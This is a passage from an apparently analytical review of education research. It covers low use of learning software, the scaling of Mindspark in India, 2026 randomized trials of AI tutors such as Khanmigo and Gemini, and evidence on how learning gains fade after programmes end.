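Software companies often publish much better results than these. *The 5 Percent Problem* (Holt, 2024) found that many of these published results cover only students who used the product as much as the company recommends. *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math* (Horn, 2024) lists the effects for four mathematics products: 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.20 SD for DreamBox, 0.22 SD for i-Ready and 0.14 SD for IXL. In each study, roughly 5 percent of students used the product as much as recommended.

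Khan Academy's figure of 0.26 SD comes from its own 2022 study of 99 school districts. Education Next's *The Practice Problem* reports that 4.7 percent of students reached the recommended 30 minutes a week. If those students gained 0.26 SD and nobody else gained anything, the average across all students would be 0.047 × 0.26 = 0.012 SD. The true average could be higher, because students who practised for 20 minutes a week probably learned something. It could also be lower, because the heavy users chose to practise and might have done well without the software. Holt found that they tended to come from richer families and already have higher scores. The 0.26 SD is therefore not comparable with the effect on participants in a randomized trial.

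Low use has many causes, including the software's design. In Education Next, Holt describes a program that treated watching an explanatory video as a hint and deducted points for it. Losing points could send students back to the start of a problem set, so few watched the videos. Holt advises schools to assume such programs will have a limited effect unless someone makes sure struggling students get enough practice.

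Adding conversational AI does not remove the problem of low use. Oreopoulos and Low found that students messaged Khanmigo in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two trials of an AI reading platform in which nearly half the students working alone never used it.

### When the operator changes

A programme can also lose its effect when a different organisation takes it over, even if the written plan stays the same. The clearest example is an experiment in Kenya by Tessa Bold and colleagues. Earlier trials had suggested that hiring extra teachers on short-term contracts raised test scores, and the government planned to hire thousands of them. The researchers randomly assigned some schools to get a contract teacher through the charity World Vision and others to get one through the government.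 Scores rose by about 0.18 SD in the charity's schools and did not rise in the government's.

Teachers in both groups had the same contracts, and differences in their qualifications and experience explained little of the gap. Bold and colleagues point instead to delays in the government's programme and to political opposition, including from the teachers' union, which wanted permanent jobs for the new teachers. A short-term contract motivates teachers to work hard only if they believe renewal depends on their effort, so the incentive was much weaker once government teachers expected to become permanent.

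The first trial had tested both the contract and an organisation that hired on time and that teachers expected to enforce the terms. A school system that buys only the software from a successful trial likewise has to replace the work that the developer's staff did.

### Mindspark in India

Mindspark, learning software from the Indian company Educational Initiatives, shows that a large expansion can still produce substantial gains. It adjusts exercises to each student's level, which helps in classrooms where many students are years behind the textbook. In the first trial, in Delhi, students who won free places in a lottery gained 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi in four and a half months. But according to J-PAL, this model was hard to expand because the students attended special centres after school and had all expressed interest in the programme.

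Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, tested a version of the Mindspark learning software that fitted into the timetable of government schools. They and their partners randomly assigned 80 schools in Rajasthan, with about 6,500 students, either to get Mindspark or to continue as before. Each treated school had a computer lab and, according to J-PAL, a local supervisor who looked after the equipment. After 18 months, students in the Mindspark schools were ahead of the comparison students by 0.22 SD in mathematics and 0.20 SD in Hindi, having learned 50 to 66 percent more.

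The Hindi gain was almost as large as in Delhi, and the mathematics gain was about 40 percent smaller. But both gains took four times as long, so students learned much less per month from the expanded version. This may be partly because the Delhi students had extra lessons after school, while the Rajasthan students used Mindspark within the normal school day. For a government, 0.22 SD in ordinary schools is still a very good result because it is well above the average in most large education trials.

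Unlike in many other expansions, the researchers adapted the programme to ordinary schools before they tested it at scale. They gave it a fixed place in the timetable, so students did not have to volunteer, and put someone in charge of the lab. Staffing the lab seems to have mattered. J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* reports that use of Mindspark fell when the programme cut lab staffing in its third year, then recovered after the people running it noticed the drop and worked with schools to fix the problem.

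Providing computers or scheduling time on them was not enough to raise test scores in two programmes described in IndiaSpend's *Tech, If Used Correctly, Could Transform Learning in India's Govt Schools*. A programme in Gujarat that replaced some ordinary lessons with computer-aided teaching lowered scores. Peru's distribution of laptops to schools had no effect on scores in mathematics or language.

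It is less clear how much Mindspark's personalization contributed. De Barros and Ganimian (2023) studied 1,528 students in 15 Rajasthan schools, all of whom used adaptive software. They randomly assigned some students to exercises at their own level and others to exercises for their grade. After nine months, the two groups' average mathematics scores did not differ, but among students who started with low scores, those given exercises at their own level were 0.22 SD ahead. A school system with many struggling students might therefore gain more from Mindspark than one where most students keep up with the curriculum.

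By 2024–25 more than 266,000 students in over 2,200 Indian government schools were using Mindspark. No trial covers all these schools, but Muralidharan and Singh found that gains in Rajasthan were proportional to the time students spent on the platform. The software records this time automatically, and they suggest that governments use it as an inexpensive check on whether new schools are running the programme properly. A fall in use would be an early warning of problems, but steady use would be weaker evidence of success, since students can spend time on the software without learning much.

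## What have AI tutors achieved in ordinary schools and universities?

Many school systems had to decide about AI before anyone knew its effects over a term or a year. By September 2026, the Miami-Dade school district had given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students, while New York City and Los Angeles had moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026). Several trials lasting two months to two years reported results in 2026, with estimated effects ranging from a loss of 0.37 SD to a gain of 0.32 SD.

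### Two years with Khanmigo

The longest of these trials is Oreopoulos and Low's test of Khanmigo in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students in grades 6 to 8 who were behind in mathematics had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. The researchers randomly assigned grades within each of 18 schools. Students in 28 grades used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during these sessions, and students in the other 25 continued their usual sessions. In those 25 comparison grades, four schools used other software alone, ten combined it with other teaching, and four used no software.

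The treated students averaged half an hour of practice a week. The timetable allowed for over two hours, but schools often shortened or cancelled sessions. Treated and comparison students attended equally often, so the practice replaced other remedial work instead of adding to it. The outcome was students' scores on MAP, a standardized mathematics test the district already gave three times a year.

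| | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of practice per treated student | 5.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Effect of assignment | 0.020 SD | 0.084 SD | 0.062 SD |
| Standard error | 0.035 SD | 0.041 SD | 0.035 SD |
| Implied effect on participants | 0.024 SD | 0.142 SD | 0.089 SD |

The second-year effect is statistically significant, but the average over both years falls just short of significance. The effect may have grown because practice nearly doubled in the second year, but the difference between the two years could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61).

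In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan argues that 0.06 and 0.08 SD understate the benefit. He prefers 0.14 SD, which he describes as the gain among students who stayed in the remedial sessions for the whole second year. Khan Academy did not design or run the trial, but Khan founded the organisation and so has an interest in the result.

Oreopoulos and Low kept everyone in the analysis and divided the second-year effect of 0.084 SD by the share of the year that treated students spent in the sessions, about 60 percent. They did not compare only the students still in the sessions, because students left when their scores rose. If Khan Academy helped, the treated students who remained would be the ones it had helped least. Among students still in the sessions, the treated group started each term 0.09 SD behind the comparison group.

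This calculation assumes that students stopped benefiting once they left. If what they had learned kept helping them, some of the 0.084 SD came from students who had already left, and Khan's preferred figure of 0.14 SD overstates the effect of taking part. The longer the benefit lasts, the larger the overstatement.

Khan is more convincing in stressing that many comparison students used other software, which is the alternative a district choosing between products would face. Khan suggests this partly explains why the effect was smaller than the 0.45 SD in an earlier Khan Academy study in India.

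The result has not yet been checked against an independent test. Khan Academy uses students' MAP scores to choose their exercises, so the practice may suit that test unusually well. Oreopoulos and Low also registered Tennessee's state mathematics exam, which has no link to the platform, as a main outcome, but its results were not final when they published in August 2026.

### What did the AI itself contribute?

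Students in the treated grades got Khan Academy's exercises and Khanmigo together, so the trial can't show what the AI added. Measuring that would require another group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

The closest comparison is an earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo by Taryn Eames and colleagues, which used the same test but was not randomized. They estimated an average gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. The gain in the second year in Tennessee was 0.0079 SD per hour. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the test scores can be explained without the AI.

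Khanmigo may have made a modest contribution to the second-year gain. At the average rate without AI, 10.8 hours of practice would have produced about 0.05 SD. The remaining gain of about 0.03 SD could come from Khanmigo, closer supervision or chance. The trial was too imprecise to detect an effect that small. Barshay (2026) writes in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that the tutor "didn't add anything", which is a little stronger than the evidence supports.

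The message records are better evidence that Khanmigo's contribution was small. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 treated students in the second year with records of their exercises. Almost all of them (96 percent) wrote to the tutor at some point, but the median student did so on just one practice day in three, and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions that included a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

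| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase answering a question from Khanmigo | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer or similar | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The short answers in the first row may show that students were making little effort, but Khanmigo asks short questions, which a student who is following along will often answer with a number.

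Oreopoulos and Low also found that treated students who mastered more skills gained more. Among those who mastered equally many skills, students who chatted more with Khanmigo gained no more than the rest. But this comparison could miss a real benefit. If Khanmigo helps students master more skills, comparing students with equal mastery removes that effect.

The version in this trial was a chat window that students had to open. On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy made the window open by default, and the researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. After the trial, a larger redesign made Khanmigo offer little before a student has tried a problem and appear automatically after a wrong answer. Khan also told Barshay of plans to give students credit for correcting a mistake with its help. The Tennessee trial tested neither the redesign nor the planned credit. Schools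 can now switch the assistant off completely, so researchers could randomly assign some classes to use Khan Academy with it and others without.

### The summer and the second year

The trial ran across a summer, but it was too imprecise to show whether the first-year gain of 0.020 SD lasted. At the start of the second year, students whose grade had used Khan Academy the year before were 0.005 SD ahead, with a standard error of 0.030 SD. That result is consistent with students having lost the whole gain or kept all of it. Detecting an effect of 0.020 SD reliably requires a standard error of about 0.007 SD, which would take roughly 18 times as many grades.

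A later comparison is also inconclusive. In the second year, students who had used Khan Academy only in the first year were 0.058 SD ahead of students never assigned to it, with a standard error of 0.064 SD.

A second year of Khan Academy appeared to add less than the first. Students assigned to it for the first time in the study's second year gained 0.219 SD, while those in their second year of using it gained 0.093 SD. If this pattern is real, a school can't forecast the benefit of a three-year programme by multiplying a one-year effect by three. But Oreopoulos and Low treat the result as exploratory. It comes from about a thousand students who were in the remedial programme's sample in both years, and students who needed remedial help twice may have been slower to improve.

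### How much do students use AI tutors?

Khan had admitted before the Tennessee results appeared that most students made little use of Khanmigo. In the SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, Susanna Loeb of Stanford likewise describes take-up of tools such as Khanmigo and the reading tutor Amira as "very low".

Loeb, Robinson and colleagues ran two trials of an unnamed AI reading platform. One took place in an after-school programme with 174 children in grades 1 to 5, and the other during the school day in a different district with 181 children in grades 1 to 3. To test whether a human helper would get children to use the platform more, the researchers gave it to everyone and randomly assigned some children to a small group with a helper. The helpers were staff in the after-school programme and middle-school students who read well in the school-day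 trial. They encouraged the children but did not teach reading.

| | After school | During school |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the platform, working alone | 39% | 47% |
| Average weekly use, working alone | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra weekly use with a helper | about 1 minute | 4.4 minutes |

These averages include children who never logged on. The plan was for two 30-minute sessions a week, and the platform's maker recommends at least 30 minutes of use a week. Children with a helper used the platform more, even though check-ins and discussion took up about half of each session. But in the after-school programme, having a helper added only about 22 minutes of use over the whole trial.

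Adding a helper did not improve reading scores in either district. Both groups had the AI and hardly anyone used it, so this result is not evidence that the AI fails to teach reading. Robinson told Chalkbeat, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" (Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*). Nobody recorded why the children didn't log on. Some may have found the platform dull, and some teachers may have preferred to spend the time on something else. The children who did use it tended to be stronger students already, so a school that buys such a platform for struggling readers may find that those readers use it least.

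A study of middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, suggests take-up can be higher. About 6,000 students had access to Goblins, a mathematics practice website where an AI tutor can chat, talk and draw on a shared whiteboard. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland analysed the results for 2025–26. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that half of the students solved at least two problems a week. Teachers chose the problems, which may have made the practice feel like ordinary schoolwork. Liu thinks it also helped that students could speak to a cartoon version of their own teacher.

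Two problems a week is a low threshold, however. Only 6 percent of students used Goblins for half an hour a week, close to the 5 percent who typically use learning software as much as its makers recommend. The share of students counted as regular users could therefore be half or 6 percent, depending on the threshold.

The students who solved two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. Liu did not randomize who used Goblins, so the regular users may already have been more motivated. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomized trial. It has promised to publish a summary of every AI evaluation it commissioned for 2025–26, including those with disappointing results, which should make its results less prone to selective reporting than most.

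### Opposite results in two university trials

Liu's other 2026 study found harm. The University of Maryland was considering an AI study assistant for all 40,000 of its students, and its provost asked Liu to test it first. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes a trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors in fall 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly assigned half of them to offer the assistant, which ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that each instructor selected.

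*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, an October 2026 working paper, reports that where instructors taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the AI assistant. Students' participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments was also 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, which is only weak evidence of harm (p < 0.10). The abstract gives only the 0.37 SD figure for grades.

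Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that the assistant can't have done this much damage because few students used it. Only about 15 percent of students with access ever opened it, and around 40 percent of those had a single session. If the whole loss came from those users, and if take-up was similar in the same-course sections, each user's grade would have to fall by 0.37 / 0.15 = 2.5 SD, a bigger effect than Bloom's two sigma and in the opposite direction. Online participation would have to fall by 6 SD per user.

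Bartanen's objection is hard to answer because it is difficult to see how an offer could have side effects this large on students who never take it up. An offer can affect such students, for example if they treat an official AI assistant as permission to use ChatGPT for their assignments, and Liu and colleagues urge readers to consider the wider use of AI at the university.

Differences between the instructors seem a more likely explanation. Instructors decide how strictly to grade and how many online activities to set, and the trial compared only 15 instructors with 15 others. If differences between instructors account for 15 percent of the variation in grades, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 0.15 SD before any adjustment for the course. The same-course comparison uses fewer instructors, so chance could affect it more, although holding the course constant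 removes some of the variation.

The trial also provides little evidence about AI tutoring as such, because most students with access were using a chatbot that could draw on the course materials, rather than a tutor. The assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. About 74 percent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11 percent were for practice or help preparing for tests.

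A larger trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), found a gain. It covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, data analysis and supply chains. Classes were randomly assigned to introduce AI tools immediately or a term later. Instructors designed their own tools with technical support from the researchers. Some built tutors that asked guiding questions or supplied practice problems, and others built simulations or characters for students to interview.

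Students in classes with the tools scored 0.32 SD higher (interval 0.06 to 0.59 SD) on exams taken without AI, which were usually supervised and on paper. The gain was 0.26 SD when every class had equal weight regardless of size. Student participation and course ratings showed no detectable change.

Li and colleagues addressed one weakness of the Maryland trial by comparing each class's results with those of the same class in earlier terms, so an instructor who always grades strictly would not distort the comparison. But, as planned in advance, they left out classes whose instructor, curriculum or exams changed substantially during the study. If introducing AI led some instructors to rewrite their exams, this could have removed different kinds of classes from the two groups. The remaining sample of 44 class-terms (one class in one term), plus earlier terms for comparison, is also small for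 a trial with 7,200 students.

The exams may also favour the AI group. Instructors knew whether their class had the tools, and those who built practice tools for their own course may have made the practice resemble the exam. When students said what they valued most about the AI, almost half mentioned practice and exam preparation, so a broader test might show a smaller gain.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier, negative results to instructors helping design the tools. That is plausible, since at Maryland most instructors received a ready-made assistant and left it on its default setting. But nobody randomly assigned instructors to build a tool or accept a standard one. The trials also differed in their subjects, outcomes and amount of technical help, any of which could have affected the results. Even with custom tools, use was uneven. One instructor said some students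 used the AI a lot and the rest used it once.

### When the AI is part of the course

In Tennessee and Maryland, students could complete their work without speaking to the AI. Trials in Sierra Leone and Taiwan used AI more regularly, and both found gains.

The Sierra Leone trial tested Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that leads students through a problem with questions and explanations. Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026) reports that it took place in 12 schools in Port Loko District. The researchers randomly assigned 24 mathematics classes to use Gemini and 24 to continue with standard lessons. Teachers in the Gemini group had to build it into half of their lessons for eight weeks, about 12 hours in total. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports uptake of 69 percent among students, more than the team had expected.

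The intention-to-treat effect was 0.258 SD (p = 0.029). This implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could range from negligible to very large. According to the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 of the 1,763 enrolled students took the final test. The main analysis covers the 1,423 with complete records. Losing a fifth of the students is a smaller problem than in Nigeria, but it could still bias the result.

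The trial tested a whole way of teaching, and teachers may have changed other things besides the software they used. Google and its partner Fab AI ran the trial themselves. They registered their plans in advance, which limits their freedom to choose a favourable analysis, but a repeat by an independent group would be more convincing.

The Taiwanese trial was narrower, because it randomized only how the platform ordered practice problems. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which took place in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Two of the researchers had also run the Turkish experiment in which unrestricted GPT-4 harmed learning. All the students had the same lessons and the same AI tutor, which withheld answers until a student had made a serious effort. Half of the students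 got a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard, and an algorithm chose each problem for the other half.

The algorithm estimates how well each student could do at the start of the topic, how well they could eventually do, and how fast they learn. After each problem, a language model counts the serious attempts the student needed and rates the quality of their conversation with the tutor, and the algorithm updates its estimates. It then simulates many sequences of problems at four levels of difficulty, picks the one that should produce the best performance, and gives the student the first problem in it. Older systems mostly used right and wrong answers, which are a poor guide in programming because a student who understands the idea may still fail on the first try over a typing error.

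On a handwritten final exam without AI, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled, because Chung and colleagues excluded those who dropped out, cheated or took a version of the course that was not comparable. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups. With 770 students, the standard error is about 0.07 SD before any adjustment, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 0.3 SD.

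Chung and colleagues say the gain equals six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, a conversion that makes a modest effect sound enormous. Their result is still useful because it concerns one specific feature of an AI tutor. According to AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*, beginners gained most, and students at lower-tier schools gained more than those at elite ones. Personalized exercises in Rajasthan also helped mainly the students who started with low scores.

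The adaptive group spent more time on the problems, made more attempts and had better conversations with the tutor. Chung and colleagues think this engagement produced the gain. It may have, but the researchers randomized only the order of problems, so something else about a well-chosen sequence could have raised both engagement and scores. The students also had an unusually strong reason to work, because homework and the final exam counted towards a government-backed certificate they could use in college applications.

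### Why do the results differ so much?

| Trial | What the comparison students had | Use of the AI | Supervision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Usual remedial work, often with other software | Median student wrote to it in 17% of sessions with a mistake | Teacher or specialist with a small group | 0.06 SD a year |
| Reading platform, two districts | The same AI, without a helper | 2 to 5 minutes a week alone | Helper for the treated group | No reading gain |
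| Study assistant, Maryland | The same or similar courses without it | 15% of students ever opened it | Students used it on their own | –0.37 SD within courses |
| Instructors' own tools, 19 universities | Similar courses, with the tools a term later | Uneven, by instructors' accounts | Instructors built and adjusted the tools | 0.32 SD |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | Standard lessons | 69% uptake | Teachers used it in lessons | 0.26 SD |
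| Adaptive problems, Taipei | The same AI tutor with a fixed order | Practice required for a certificate | Lectures plus required homework | 0.15 SD |

Only four of these trials compare AI with no AI. In the Taipei trial, both groups used the AI tutor, so the 0.15 SD gain is the benefit of better problem ordering, and the tutor's own effect is unknown. The reading trials measured the effect of a human helper.

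The most obvious difference among the remaining four studies is take-up. It was very low at Maryland, and students in Tennessee rarely talked to Khanmigo, while teachers in Sierra Leone brought Gemini into the lesson. Low take-up is a good explanation for small effects, but it can't explain Maryland's large negative estimate and is the main reason to doubt that result.

It is also unclear how much more students would learn if schools got them to use an AI tutor more. In the short experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues with 6,997 students, the AI appeared automatically. Chalkbeat reports that a week later, students who had practised with it were only slightly more likely to answer similar questions correctly without it. Oreopoulos and Low call the effect small and imprecise. The Turkish students who used GPT-4 to get answers used it a lot and learned less.

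Whether an adult supervised the students is a poor guide to which programs succeeded, and what the adult did may matter more. In Tennessee, an adult led each small group, but students decided for themselves whether to ask Khanmigo anything, and they ignored it. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, teachers planned lessons around the AI.

Much of the gap between the Tennessee and Sierra Leone results could come from differences in what the comparison groups received. Oreopoulos and Low report that mathematics software without conversational AI generally raises scores by 0.05 to 0.20 SD. If the software used in the Tennessee comparison grades raised scores by 0.10 SD, then Khan Academy with Khanmigo would have beaten remedial teaching without software by about 0.16 SD, more than twice the effect the trial measured.

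The choice of test also affects the results. MAP covers a broad range of mathematics, most of which students won't have practised in 11 hours, while the university exams covered the course that the AI tools were built to support.

Chance may explain more of the spread in results than it first appears. The estimates from Sierra Leone and Tennessee differ by about 0.20 SD, with a standard error of about 0.12 SD, so two equally effective programmes could fairly often produce results this far apart. The gap between the two university trials is probably too wide to be due to chance alone, but it would be explained if the Maryland estimate reflected the effect of its instructors more than that of its AI.

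## How much of a learning gain lasts after a programme ends?

Nearly all the effects described so far come from tests that students took while a programme was running or soon after it stopped. Few researchers trace the same students and test them again later. When they do, they usually find that a third to a half of the average gain has disappeared within a year. Estimates of the gain remaining in later years are lower and much less certain.

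### Persistence rates

Watts and colleagues drew their follow-ups from eight earlier meta-analyses, on subjects ranging from phonics to preventing drug use among teenagers. Of the 305 studies they reviewed, they dropped 109 that lacked random assignment and another 89 that hadn't retested the same students at least six months after the programme ended. They also required the same test both times, which left 461 outcomes from 87 programmes. According to the project's *MERF protocol* (2024), Bailey and Watts chose the eight meta-analyses themselves, so the collection is varied but isn't a systematic sample of education research.

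On average, the programmes lasted about seven months and the children were about eight years old. Roughly half taught reading or language, roughly half taught social and emotional skills, and only 8 percent taught mathematics.

| Time since the programme ended | Outcomes | Effect at the end | Effect at follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 months | 431 | 0.31 SD | 0.21 SD | 68% |
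| 1 to 2 years | 90 | 0.25 SD | 0.07 SD | 28% |
| 2 to 3 years | 33 | 0.26 SD | 0.08 SD | 31% |
| 3 to 4 years | 30 | 0.35 SD | 0.10 SD | 29% |
| More than 4 years | 13 | 0.49 SD | 0.14 SD | 29% |

Each row compares the average effect at follow-up with the average effect on the same outcomes at the end of the programme. The later rows describe different programmes, and the outcomes that researchers followed for longest had started with the largest effects. The rise in the follow-up column after the second year therefore doesn't show that effects grow again.

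The share remaining stays close to 30 percent from the second year onwards, which would suggest that fade-out levels off, but the later rows contain few outcomes and the second-year figure depends on the method. Watts and colleagues gave more weight to precise estimates, which puts the share remaining after one to two years at 28 percent. Weighting studies by the number of students instead raises it to 62 percent. The first-year figure is more stable, ranging from 58 to 74 percent across all the methods they tried.

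### Forecasting the later effect

An average does not tell a school what to expect from the particular programme it has bought. Watts and colleagues therefore treated persistence as a forecasting problem. If two programmes both end with an effect of 0.30 SD, can anything else about them show which will have the larger effect a year later? They fitted a line through the 431 pairs of early and later effects:

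effect after 6 to 12 months = 0.06 + 0.46 × effect at the end

The persistence rate in this model is 0.46, so each extra 0.10 SD at the end of a programme predicts an extra 0.046 SD at follow-up. For a programme with no measured effect at the end, the model predicts a follow-up effect of 0.06 SD.

| Effect at the end | Predicted effect after 6 to 12 months | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 0.11 SD | 106% |
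| 0.30 SD | 0.20 SD | 66% |
| 0.60 SD | 0.34 SD | 56% |

There are good reasons not to take the formula literally when it implies that a small effect doesn't fade at all. The constant of 0.06 SD may reflect real benefits that the first test missed, but Watts and colleagues warn that it may also contain errors and peculiarities of individual studies, and so may not reappear when a programme expands. Random error in the early effects also tends to flatten the fitted line, which lowers the slope and raises the constant, although errors that affect both tests have the opposite effect. As a rule of thumb, Watts and colleagues suggest halving the initial effect.

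*Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same collection, covered 86 trials with 56,662 participants and 450 outcomes. According to *Timing Matters*, a review of research on reading progress, it found a persistence rate for cognitive skills of 45 percent after 6 to 12 months and 18 percent after one to two years. The 2025 analysis puts the second rate at 17 percent, but the two analyses share most of their data, so their agreement is not a replication. The 17 percent estimate is also very imprecise, with a plausible range from below zero to nearly 40 percent.

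In the 2024 analysis, gains in social and emotional skills faded at about the same rate as academic gains in the first year. This was a test of the popular theory that social and emotional gains last longer.

In the 2025 analysis, Watts and colleagues tested twelve features of programmes, including length, subject, parental involvement and whether they added time to the school day. The persistence rate was 47 percent for programmes that lasted seven months or more and 51 percent for shorter ones. Two features seemed to matter. The rate was 56 percent for children older than seven, compared with 33 percent for younger ones, and 49 percent for programmes that worked on either academic or social skills, compared with 15 percent for those that tried to improve both. But with twelve tests, one or two differences this large could easily arise by chance, and the age difference reversed in the second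 year.

Persistence varied a lot between programmes. The model implies that the true rate for most of them is between zero and about 95 percent. The features that Watts and colleagues recorded explained hardly any of this variation. Of 199 effects larger than 0.20 SD, 37 had not shrunk a year later, and they found nothing that those 37 had in common. So the size of the first effect is a useful predictor of the size of the later effect, and the features of programme design measured so far add little.

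### Why do gains fade?

The simplest explanation for fade-out is that students forget. Research on adults supports this, since effects fade even when the comparison group has no reason to improve. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026), in an Education Next article, also cite John Protzko's review of programmes that raised children's IQ. After these programmes ended, the treated children's scores fell and the comparison children's did not rise. This also counts against the theory that fade-out occurs because the benefits spread to the comparison group. However, an IQ score compares a child with others of the same age, so it can fall when the child is still learning but more slowly than before.

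In school subjects, the comparison group usually catches up. In *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs*, Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026) combined four randomized trials of Building Blocks, an American preschool mathematics curriculum, covering 3,381 children in 166 schools. Comparison children learned at a fairly steady pace through preschool and kindergarten, while children with Building Blocks learned faster in preschool and more slowly in kindergarten. Their lead shrank from 0.26 SD at the end of preschool to 0.10 SD a year later. Average scores kept rising in both groups, so there was no sign of widespread forgetting, though a rising average could hide some.

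Watts, Botvin and colleagues then split the schools into 41 small groups, each containing treated and comparison schools, to see where the lead lasted. The size of the early effect was again the best predictor of the later effect, and about 40 percent of it persisted. This pattern held even in the few groups where Building Blocks seemed to have done harm, so early losses faded as well as early gains. That is mildly reassuring about the harm in the Turkish experiment, although a study of one preschool curriculum is weak evidence about teenagers who copy answers from a chatbot.

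With the early effect held constant, less of the lead survived where the comparison children learned more in kindergarten. For every extra SD they gained, the remaining effect was 0.53 SD smaller. This fits the catch-up explanation, but part of the relationship is automatic. If the comparison children in one group of schools do well on the kindergarten test by chance, their measured learning goes up and the measured effect of Building Blocks goes down, even if neither has really changed. With about four schools in each group, these chance differences could be large. Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence*, looked for the same pattern across many programmes and found only a weak one.

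Many early-childhood researchers think preschool gains fade because of what happens next in school. If a kindergarten teacher spends the year on counting because half the class can't count, the children who learned to count in preschool have little new to learn. On this view, better teaching afterwards should preserve the gain. The best support comes from Rucker Johnson and Kirabo Jackson, who found in 2019 that the effects of Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor families, lasted better among children who went on to better-funded schools.

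Other evidence suggests that schools can't count on good follow-up lessons to protect the advantage a programme gave. Pedro Carneiro and colleagues ran an experiment that randomly assigned children to classrooms throughout elementary school. The benefit of having had an effective teacher faded just as much for children whose next teacher was also effective. In the Building Blocks trials, the programme group's lead faded faster in schools where children learned more afterwards. Bailey and colleagues point out that good teaching often helps the weakest students most, so it can shrink a lead by raising the comparison group. Such teaching may still be worth having, since both groups end up knowing more.

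A lead can also disappear because the test no longer measures it. Almost every child eventually learns the whole alphabet, and at that ceiling an alphabet test can't show who learned it first. Rosengarten and colleagues tested whether gains in skills with a ceiling, like letter knowledge and phonics, fade faster than gains in open-ended skills, like vocabulary and reading comprehension, and found the opposite. In the same collection of trials, where 91 percent of the academic outcomes were in reading and language, the persistence rate after 6 to 12 months was 48 percent for skills with a ceiling and 25 percent for open-ended ones.

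The difference may not be real. It almost vanished when Rosengarten and colleagues accounted for the children's ages, and the three people who sorted the tests initially disagreed about nearly a third of them. The result is still evidence against ceilings as the main cause of fade-out in the first year. If children had hit a ceiling, their scores would also have bunched together, but the spread of scores stayed the same or widened by up to a fifth.

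That widening in the spread of scores can itself make a gain appear to shrink slightly. Suppose a programme puts students 3 points ahead on a test with an SD of 10, an effect of 0.30 SD. If the SD grows to 12 by the following year and the students are still 3 points ahead, the effect is 0.25 SD, a sixth smaller. This can explain part of the measured fade-out, but far from all of it.

Catch-up is the best-supported explanation for why gains fade among young children in school, and forgetting probably matters more for skills that nobody goes on to teach. Few trials allow researchers to separate the two, because that requires checking whether each student can still answer the individual questions they could answer before.

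### Is "catch-up" a kinder name for the same loss?

In a randomized trial, the comparison group shows what would have happened to the treated students without the programme. If the two groups have equal scores two years later, the treated students know no more than they would have known anyway. Some researchers dislike calling this "fade-out". They argue that the treated children haven't lost anything and the others have caught up, which makes the result sound fair and welcome. Bailey and colleagues reject this argument because the comparison students would have reached that level whether or not the programme existed, so the programme did not cause their progress.

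Many programmes also serve children who are behind. When the effect of such a programme fades, the treated and control groups may be level with each other but still well behind the rest of their age group, which is the problem the programme was meant to address.

"Catch-up" is still the more accurate description of how scores often move, and the distinction can affect what a programme is worth. If the comparison students drew level because their schools paid for remedial lessons, rather than through ordinary teaching, the programme saved the cost of those lessons for the students who took part. A student who understood fractions a year early could also use them for that year. Neither benefit changes the forecast of later test scores. Once the other children have "caught up" on a test, the programme's effect on that test is zero.

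### Follow-ups of tutoring

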